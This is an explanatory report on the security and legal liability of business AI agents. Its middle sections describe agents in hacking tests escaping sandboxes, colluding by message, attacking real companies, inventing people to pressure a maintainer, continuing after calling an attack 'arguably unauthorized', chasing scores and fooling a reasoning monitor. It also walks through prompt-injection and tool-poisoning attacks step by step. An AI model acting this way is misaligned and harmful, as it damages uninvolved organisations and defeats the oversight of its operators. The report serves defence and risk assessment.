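A session here means one continuous run with the same text in the model's context. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says that the agent shouldn't work autonomously and that a person or another reliable check must approve its actions.

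The wholesaler's agent has all three. Removing any one of them would block the attack on supplier 114's bank details, but each removal costs the wholesaler something:

| Property removed | New permissions | What the wholesaler loses |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted inputs | The agent reads only purchase orders and delivery records that staff have entered | Staff have to type in the details of each invoice |
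| B, sensitive systems and data | The agent reads invoices in a sandbox, with no access to the mailbox, supplier records or bank | The agent can extract figures but can't match or pay anything |
| C, changes and outside communication | The agent prepares payments and emails, and staff release them | Staff have to check each one, and may stop checking carefully |

The last row is the most practical for a small firm if it has few enough payments for staff to review properly. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes.

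Meta allows an agent to swap properties during a session if the attack still can't run from start to finish. For example, an agent could research a supplier on the open web, then permanently lose its internet connection before opening the wholesaler's files. Any text an attacker had planted would still be in the model's context, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

Leung and colleagues treat the trifecta as a design fault that calls for controls before insurance cover. This makes sense for an insurer, who can see a vulnerable combination of permissions before any loss. The insurer can ask which of the three properties an agent lacks without estimating how often attackers would succeed in tricking its model.

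### Two attacks with real victims in 2026

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The wallet belonged to a service called Bankr, whose agent carries out transactions. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-written summary, says that a message in Morse code on the social network X tricked Grok and Bankr's agent into transferring 3 billion DRB tokens. It values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

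One message was enough because of the agent's permissions. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. No xAI employee managed Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible, which unlocked the transfer tools, so an outsider could widen the agent's permissions before using them.

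This was a theft, but the final loss was much smaller than the headline figures. Bankr's founder said 80% of the funds had come back, which left about $30,000 in dispute on the lower valuation. The recovery depended on what people did after the transfer, but a cap on transfers would have limited the loss even if no one had returned the money.

The takeover of Instagram accounts in spring 2026 affected far more people, but it is a doubtful example of prompt injection. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Telegram users were sharing instructions for getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset other people's passwords. Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach occurred on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. The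 Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers this figure an upper bound, because some of the people who reset passwords may have owned the accounts.

At-Bay presents the case as prompt injection and says that the attackers manipulated the AI. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the AI tool worked as intended. The company blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address for a password reset belonged to the account. The missing check matters more than whether anyone deceived the model. Anyone could ask for a reset link for someone else's account to be sent to their own address, and the software behind the assistant sent it. If that software had compared the addresses, the request would have failed however persuasive the attacker was.

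### Misleading descriptions and malicious add-ons

Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the descriptions of all its tools at every step, so a hostile description can affect a run even if the agent never uses that tool. If the wholesaler adds a free currency converter whose description tells the model to copy the supplier list into each conversion request, the model receives that instruction along with the wholesaler's own rules. Someone who approves the converter based on its name and icon may never see the instruction.

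A tool's code can also be malicious. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark had started sending a hidden copy of every email to an address its developer controlled. The connector added the extra recipient after the model had proposed an ordinary message, so the attack didn't depend on misleading the model. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a compromised tool can attack both by running hostile code and by returning hostile text. Some developers therefore offer directories of vetted tools, although an update can make a tool unsafe after it has been vetted.

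A 2026 incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent, shows how far an attacker might get from a seemingly modest permission. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, describes how the company set up an AI agent in December 2025 to sort the problem reports that people filed on its GitHub page. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands on a temporary computer. Its GitHub credential could only read Cline's code and write to the reports. But an instruction in a report's title could have led to Cline's publishing credentials:

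1. The agent reads the title and runs the attacker's commands.
2. The commands fill a storage area that the agent's computer shares with the company's nightly release process, which pushes out the genuine files.
3. The attacker puts altered files in their place.
4. The release process loads the altered files, which then run with access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline acted only after he made it public on 9 February. The company removed the agent within 30 minutes, but staff deleted the wrong token while replacing credentials and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the email and errands agent described earlier. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised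 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

The unauthorised release did happen, but Cline says it contained no malicious code and that nobody obtained user data. It is less certain how the publisher got the token. The blog post that LWN quotes says the publisher used prompt injection. Rizwan describes that route and the later use of the token, but doesn't expressly say that one led to the other. Khan says in a note reproduced by the AI Incident Database that he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository.

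The sorting agent appeared to satisfy Meta's rule of two. It read strangers' text and could run commands, but its owner had given it no sensitive data. The shared storage unintentionally gave it the missing property. To apply the rule properly, an owner has to trace everything an agent's commands can affect, which is much harder than reading the list of rights on its token.

### Stolen tokens and stolen computing

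An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to deceive the model. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker had stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from those Salesforce accounts. Google said that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

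This theft did not involve the AI. An investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant found that the intruder had entered Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier and from there reached the system where Drift's tokens were stored. Salesforce accepted the intruder's requests because the tokens were genuine. The intruder then searched the exported records for passwords and access keys, so a customer who had pasted a password into a support request could face a second break-in elsewhere.

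Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, which stopped further exports but couldn't retrieve the stolen data. Narrower tokens would have reduced the theft. A chat agent that logs new sales enquiries needs to create records, and perhaps look up a few, but it seldom needs to export years of support requests. Drift's customers could lose data even if their own security was excellent, because one supplier held tokens for all of them.

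Thieves also attack developers to get such tokens. At-Bay describes a May 2026 campaign in which a group called TeamPCP first compromised 172 software packages used to build AI products. A week later, in under six hours, the group put code designed to steal cloud credentials and access tokens into more than 5,500 GitHub repositories. The packages had over 500 million downloads between them, but that figure doesn't show how many people installed a compromised version.

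Some attackers want only computing power. They steal the key to a company's account with a model provider and run their own work on it, which security companies call *LLMjacking*. At-Bay says it has received several claims in which attackers used stolen keys to run large numbers of queries through policyholders' OpenAI accounts. In one case the monthly bill reached nearly six figures. These claims are better evidence of loss than a demonstration, because businesses received the bills and reported them to an insurer, but they don't show whether At-Bay paid.

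A hard spending limit at the provider works against LLMjacking as well as against an agent stuck in a loop. If the provider allows it, the owner can also restrict a key to requests from its own servers, so that a copied key is useless elsewhere. Neither measure helps if the thief uses the agent's own server.

### How often do injections succeed?

Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on how many times the attacker can try. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February 2026, includes a test in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, which Anthropic's safeguards reduced to 57.1%. In a coding test, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts. A low attack success rate in coding is therefore weak evidence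 of how well the same model resists attacks in a web browser.

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 would almost always succeed. The measured 78.6% is lower because every attempt failed in some of the test situations, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. An agent's owner can't assume that the agent's task is one where every attempt would fail.

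A test from outside the laboratories found lower rates per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition organised by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 8,600 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

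Both tests used models that have since been replaced, so they are a poor guide to the rates for this autumn's agents. The effect of repeated attempts is likely to last longer, since a thief can send another invoice with almost no effort. An owner can make repeated attempts harder by suspending the agent or blocking the sender after the first refused payment to an unknown account.

Many businesses put a filter in front of the model to detect hostile text. Attackers get past many of these filters when they can test them and adapt their wording. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

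### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which separates an agent's instructions from untrusted data, much as programmers do to prevent SQL injection. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and extracts values from it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from and checks those values against the owner's policies before every tool call.

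For the wholesaler's request to pay invoice 2207 from supplier 114, the first model might write this simplified program:

```
invoice = read_invoice(2207)
amount  = extract(invoice, "amount due")
account = account_on_file(supplier 114)
issue_payment(supplier 114, account, amount)
```

The first model writes these four lines without seeing the invoice. Hidden text in the invoice can affect what the second model extracts as the amount due, but it can't add a fifth line that changes the supplier's bank details. If the lines also took the account number from the invoice, the interpreter would mark it as coming from an outsider, and a policy could block the payment. The amount also comes from the invoice, so a careful owner would have the policy compare it with the purchase order.

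On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent's developers also used, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The defended agent therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. CaMeL's guarantees depend on policies that somebody has to write. Because they don't depend on recognising hostile text, a cleverly worded attack has no advantage over a crude one.

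CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. It works less well when the agent has to read something to find out what to do next, such as when the finance manager tells it to "deal with whatever the suppliers have asked for". The program then has to either let outside text influence the choice of action or stop and ask the manager.

This separation also cannot detect false evidence. At-Bay describes a fraud ring that sent retailers AI-generated pictures of damaged goods in 2026, collected instant refunds and kept the products. The retailers lost $800,000 before anyone noticed. The pictures needed no hidden instructions, because the refund systems were designed to pay for damaged goods and accepted the pictures as evidence. CaMeL would have correctly recorded that each picture came from a customer, without detecting that it was fake.

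### What a deceived agent can still do

Narrow permissions limit the loss even if the attack on the model succeeds completely. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a useful measure, the maximum completed effect, which is the most serious result an agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

For the wholesaler, the same invoice with the same hidden text could lead to very different results:

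| Permissions | The most a fully deceived agent could do |
|---|---|
| It can edit supplier records, pay any account and email anyone | Send the whole bank balance and every supplier's file to the thief |
| It can pay matched invoices to accounts on file, up to $40,000 a day, and email only addresses on file | Pay real suppliers earlier than the wholesaler intended, or send one supplier's file to another |
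| It can read invoices and prepare payments for staff to release | Give staff a false but convincing payment to approve |

These results assume that the payment service or another separate program enforces the limits, as the earlier payment policy required. With the middle set of permissions, an outside thief gets no money because they have no account on file. A dishonest supplier already on the list could still get a genuine invoice paid before delivering the goods.

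Permissions are less effective when an action's meaning matters more than its size. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract. An attacker could prompt the same purchase by planting a reminder. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

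Payment limits also don't protect data. OpenAI notes that even if each outgoing message needs approval, the agent may already have read sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route. With the record-level limits and short retention described earlier, hidden text in supplier 114's invoice can expose the records of one supplier instead of 300.

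## What happens when an agent acts on systems outside its task?

An agent can break into a stranger's systems even when nobody has deceived it or stolen its credentials. This happened several times in 2026, mostly during tests of hacking skill. In these tests, the agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop ordinary customers from using the model for hacking, so that they can measure its full ability.

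### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the breach.

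OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several of the company's models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes allowed access to one internal service, which supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. The agents exploited flaws in this service to exchange messages with each other and get online.

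They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Another agent took control of part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its own customers' data. It doesn't say how much the response cost Hugging Face.

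Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 took part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, so the account of how the behaviour developed comes mainly from OpenAI.

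### The incidents in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents, all in exercises built by Irregular, a security testing company. It later found a fourth, from January. In each case, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

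| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security vendor's database |
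| An unreleased research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties | It stopped when it concluded that the accounts were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort the task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no more severe than the others |

An OpenAI model made almost the same mistake as Opus 4.7. OpenAI (2026) says the name of a fictional target in one of Irregular's tests happened to match a real web address. The model broke into that website and operated it with credentials it found there. Irregular identified no effect beyond the site's own data. It also told OpenAI about related incidents at other laboratories, which OpenAI doesn't name.

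### Reports from Australia and Spain

Two later reports are harder to assess. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says it emerged in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database "while conducting research". This case is much closer to ordinary business use than the hacking tests are if "research" means that the agent was looking something up for a user, but not if it means an experiment at OpenAI.

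ITPro adds that OpenAI and Anthropic "could be" investigating tens of thousands of breaches involving their agents. But after finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and reports no other case as severe or worse. There could still be many minor ones.

*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The case may not belong in this section, because if a criminal was directing the agent, it was a conventional cyber attack with a new tool. The agent acted outside its task only if its owner had given it a different one.

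### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident but counted its runs, which allows comparisons. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

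The totals conceal a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 |

These runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online for others to find, and later agents used them. Even the single GPT-5.6 Sol run involved a token that another developer's agent had left in public. Without the first few runs, there might have been far fewer than ten such runs.

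AISI then used simulations, which put no outsider at risk, to test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship, for supply-chain attacks. These attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI's own tests seem to show the opposite. In its alignment tests overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break the rules meant to keep it safe and secure. Both results could be right, since a model can break rules less often overall and still break one particular rule more often. An insurer that asked only for the developer's overall figure would miss such an increase.

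### Why these rates don't apply to ordinary business use

Unlike AISI's agents, which were told to attack something, the wholesaler's payments agent is told to pay invoices, and most of its runs give it no reason to look for weaknesses in anyone's network. The tests also sometimes had no legitimate solution, and they were long. Anthropic's seven affected runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

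Safeguards also make a large difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. That rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. Anthropic estimates that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and that Claude Code's automatic checks would have blocked two of them.

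Dividing AISI's 21% figure for Mythos 5 by 100 still wouldn't give a business rate, because the two numbers come from different tests and different models. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that can't be used as a business rate either, because the search missed a group of runs that included the fourth incident. Nobody has published a count of out-of-scope actions alongside the number of ordinary business tasks, and an insurer would need both to calculate a rate.

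The lack of known cases in ordinary use is only weak reassurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that the risk rises sharply when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and leaves it unsupervised. Businesses increasingly use agents this way, and many have no monitoring that would detect an agent attacking somebody else.

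### Why did the agents do it?

Misconfigured tests are the simplest explanation. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is very likely true, and it fits the fact that models from two developers attacked real organisations during one testing company's exercises. But it explains only how the models reached outside organisations. It also doesn't account for the incidents involving AISI's agents, which had been given internet access deliberately, or OpenAI's agents, which broke through the isolation themselves.

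The evidence that OpenAI's agents were pursuing a score is strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a way to cheat on the tasks within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Some agents had read that the public version of ExploitGym checks how an agent obtained a flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve any agent's score.

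However, cheating is common and attacks on outsiders are not, so a search for shortcuts can't be the only cause of a break-in. The Decoder reports that all five models in an earlier set of AISI hacking tests tried to get around the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Some of these attempts were shortcuts inside the simulation, which harm nobody.

Unclear instructions may be part of the cause. None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems the model could attack. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. AISI had listed which networks were in and out of bounds, but hadn't said what the agents could do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

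Clearer instructions would not have been enough, though. Some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says that AISI found Astra also went out of bounds in a minority of cases where the task's scope was explicit. At OpenAI, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal.

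Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the model tends to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and is willing to risk harm to finish it. It found no single cause for these faults in the model's training.

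Differences between models in the same test also support this explanation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But disposition can vary. Some OpenAI agents refused to join the attack, and one stopped because the action was out of bounds, then resumed when another agent posted "GO".

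The most plausible explanation combines all four. A difficult task gives the agent a reason to look further, vague instructions don't rule out using other people's systems, an open connection lets the agent reach them, and the model's disposition affects whether it stops. The wholesaler can address the first without technical work. If its agent has to recover a refund from a supplier who never replies, the instructions should let it report failure and hand the matter to staff.

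### What network limits and narrow credentials can stop

A network limit works on this kind of failure because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving test agents internet access, and it is building finer controls into its simulated networks. The wholesaler's sandbox allows connections only to a short list of destinations, so it would block an agent from reaching most strangers' computers.

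The Hugging Face incident shows how such a list can fail. OpenAI's sandboxes allowed access to only one internal service, but that service could reach the internet. As with the shared storage at Cline, the owner has to check what each permitted system can itself reach. An agent can also affect outside systems through email. AISI's agent did much of its work by writing to people, and a payments agent that can email anyone could try to persuade a supplier's clerk to cancel an invoice. Limiting the agent to approved recipients reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the clerk is probably one of them.

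Narrowing an agent's credentials helps less here, because agents that act outside their task tend to use credentials that belong to others. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already public, and Mythos 5 obtained its access to the security vendor's database from a machine that had installed its package. The wholesaler would reduce this risk more by deleting suppliers' passwords from old emails than by further narrowing its own tokens.

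Monitoring can shorten an incident. AISI ended all its test runs within an hour of a security alert, although the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI says that its system for reading models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but the system wasn't running on those tests. Such a system can be fooled. When Anthropic ran a similar one on the Mythos 5 transcript, it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated and raised no alarm. A check on where the agent is connecting can't be fooled by such a claim.

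### Why the loss falls on strangers

An organisation whose systems are entered by someone else's agent can't choose the agent's permissions, see its log or switch it off, as the agent's owner can. It may not even know whose agent it is, as Hugging Face didn't for at least five days. Until it finds out, it has to respond as it would to a criminal's intrusion, by investigating, replacing every exposed credential and working out whose data the agent saw. It has to pay for this work first, and the law determines whether the agent's owner must repay it.

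The owner's limits on the agent don't cap this loss. Suppose the wholesaler's agent published a faulty program that 15 other firms installed, and each firm spent $20,000 checking its systems. The total would be $300,000, and the $40,000 daily payment limit would not have applied, because the agent made no payments.

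## Who is liable for an agent's action, and how is the cause proved?

The 15 firms that installed the wholesaler's faulty program can recover their $300,000 only if the wholesaler is legally responsible for the loss. The wholesaler's liability insurance has the same condition, although it typically covers legal fees even when someone only claims that the wholesaler owes them money. If the wholesaler repays the firms voluntarily to keep their business, its insurer usually won't reimburse it.

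Nobody can sue the agent itself. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, as Li explains, and the law attributes what they do to their owners. But an owner doesn't have to pay for every loss its agent causes, because the claimant still needs a legal ground:

| Route | What the claimant generally has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The owner broke a promise to the claimant | The agent orders 20 food mixers and the wholesaler refuses to pay |
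| Negligence | The owner owed the claimant a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the loss | The agent publishes a faulty program that other firms install |
| Agency | Someone acted for the owner, with real or apparent authority | A bookkeeping firm runs the agent on the wholesaler's behalf and breaks a promise to a supplier |
| Product liability | A defective product harmed a person or their property | A version sold for home use erases a customer's family photographs |
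| Data protection | An organisation handled personal data unlawfully | The agent emails 4,000 customers' details to the wrong hotel |
| Computer misuse | Someone deliberately entered a computer without permission | The agent logs in to a supplier's accounts system with a password it found |

Someone with no prior relationship with the defendant would usually sue for negligence, but many courts restrict these claims when the claimant has lost only money. The 15 firms might therefore struggle to recover their costs even if the wholesaler was careless.

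In agency law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for somebody else. An AI agent doesn't qualify, but the company that supplies it might. Li cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a California district court allowed a discrimination case over hiring software to go ahead in July 2024. If a software supplier counts as the employer's agent, both could be directly liable, but the court has not found either liable.

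Agency law also protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone has authority. If courts treat AI agents the same way, the wholesaler's $10,000 rule won't help it much against a supplier who received an ordinary-looking order for $12,000 and didn't know about the rule.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns Air Canada's website chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it also linked to the airline's policy page, which excluded applications made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused to apply the reduction.

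In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's false answer and lost money.

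Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The decision has little formal weight because, as Business Law Today points out, it didn't come from a court. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought its analysis rather superficial. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The result is unsurprising, since a company would also be liable for a false statement on an ordinary web page.

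Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, and a person then decided to buy the tickets. When the payments agent sends money to the wrong firm, by contrast, nobody has relied on a false statement, and the loss may fall on the agent's owner. If the chatbot had been able to issue refunds and had paid Moffatt against the airline's policy, Air Canada would have been the one asking for money back. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether the airline could have recovered the payment.

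### Contracts that software makes

US law has long accepted that software can make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The wholesaler will therefore usually have to honour its agent's orders.

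The model law lets an individual cancel some mistakes made when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to correct them. This wouldn't help a wholesaler whose agent ordered 200 mixers instead of 20, because no individual made the mistake. The wholesaler would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is more likely to help if the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was wrong.

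The seller's knowledge is harder to establish when the seller is also using software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. The majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the trading software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the trades. That test works better for a program with fixed rules than for a language model, whose owner may not know what order it will propose.

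### California and the European Union

In California, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused it autonomously. This rule is in section 1714.46, added by AB 316 and reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines AI to cover machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, so the definition would include the payments agent.

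The section doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The wholesaler couldn't defend a claim by arguing that its agent acted on its own, but it could argue that the vendor's faulty update caused the loss or that the claimant ignored an obvious warning.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's old rules on product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. Software developers now count as manufacturers, including developers of AI systems (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). The directive also covers software a customer uses online (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024).

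The directive's original text applied to products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026". The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so a product launched on 9 December is covered. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). This exception could matter a great deal for AI agents because developers update them often.

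However, the directive doesn't cover most losses in this field. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes it as covering damage to natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. The wholesaler couldn't use it to recover the misdirected $60,000, but a private user whose agent erased personal files might have a claim. To help that user prove it, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

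### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on agents and computer-misuse law concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and sued in November 2025. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* on 4 August 2026. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which requires that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never connect to Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon and uses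 the assistant as a tool to do so. They were also reluctant to read the law in a way that could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

The ruling is narrow. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence), or under anti-hacking law if it exercised more control over the assistant. The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

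*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the court. Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It also blocked Muse, Meta's shopping assistant, with a pop-up citing the conditions Amazon customers had accepted.

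At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), and neither side has won.

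The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites the agents visit. Vendors of many business agents can't follow this advice, because the agents run on the vendors' servers. If the payments agent logged in to a supplier's system from its vendor's servers, the vendor's own computers would have made the connection, so the vendor couldn't rely on the fact that protected Perplexity. The supplier would still have to show that someone intended the access, even though the wholesaler had asked only for a refund. Negligence would probably be a better claim, or breach of contract if the wholesaler had accepted the system's terms of use.

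### How contracts divide the loss

A typical business agent involves at least three companies. The *deployer* uses the agent in its business, the *agent vendor* sells the software, and the *model provider* supplies the language model. The injured party usually claims against the deployer first, because that is the company it knows. The deployer can then try to pass the loss on, but its contracts may leave it with most of the cost.

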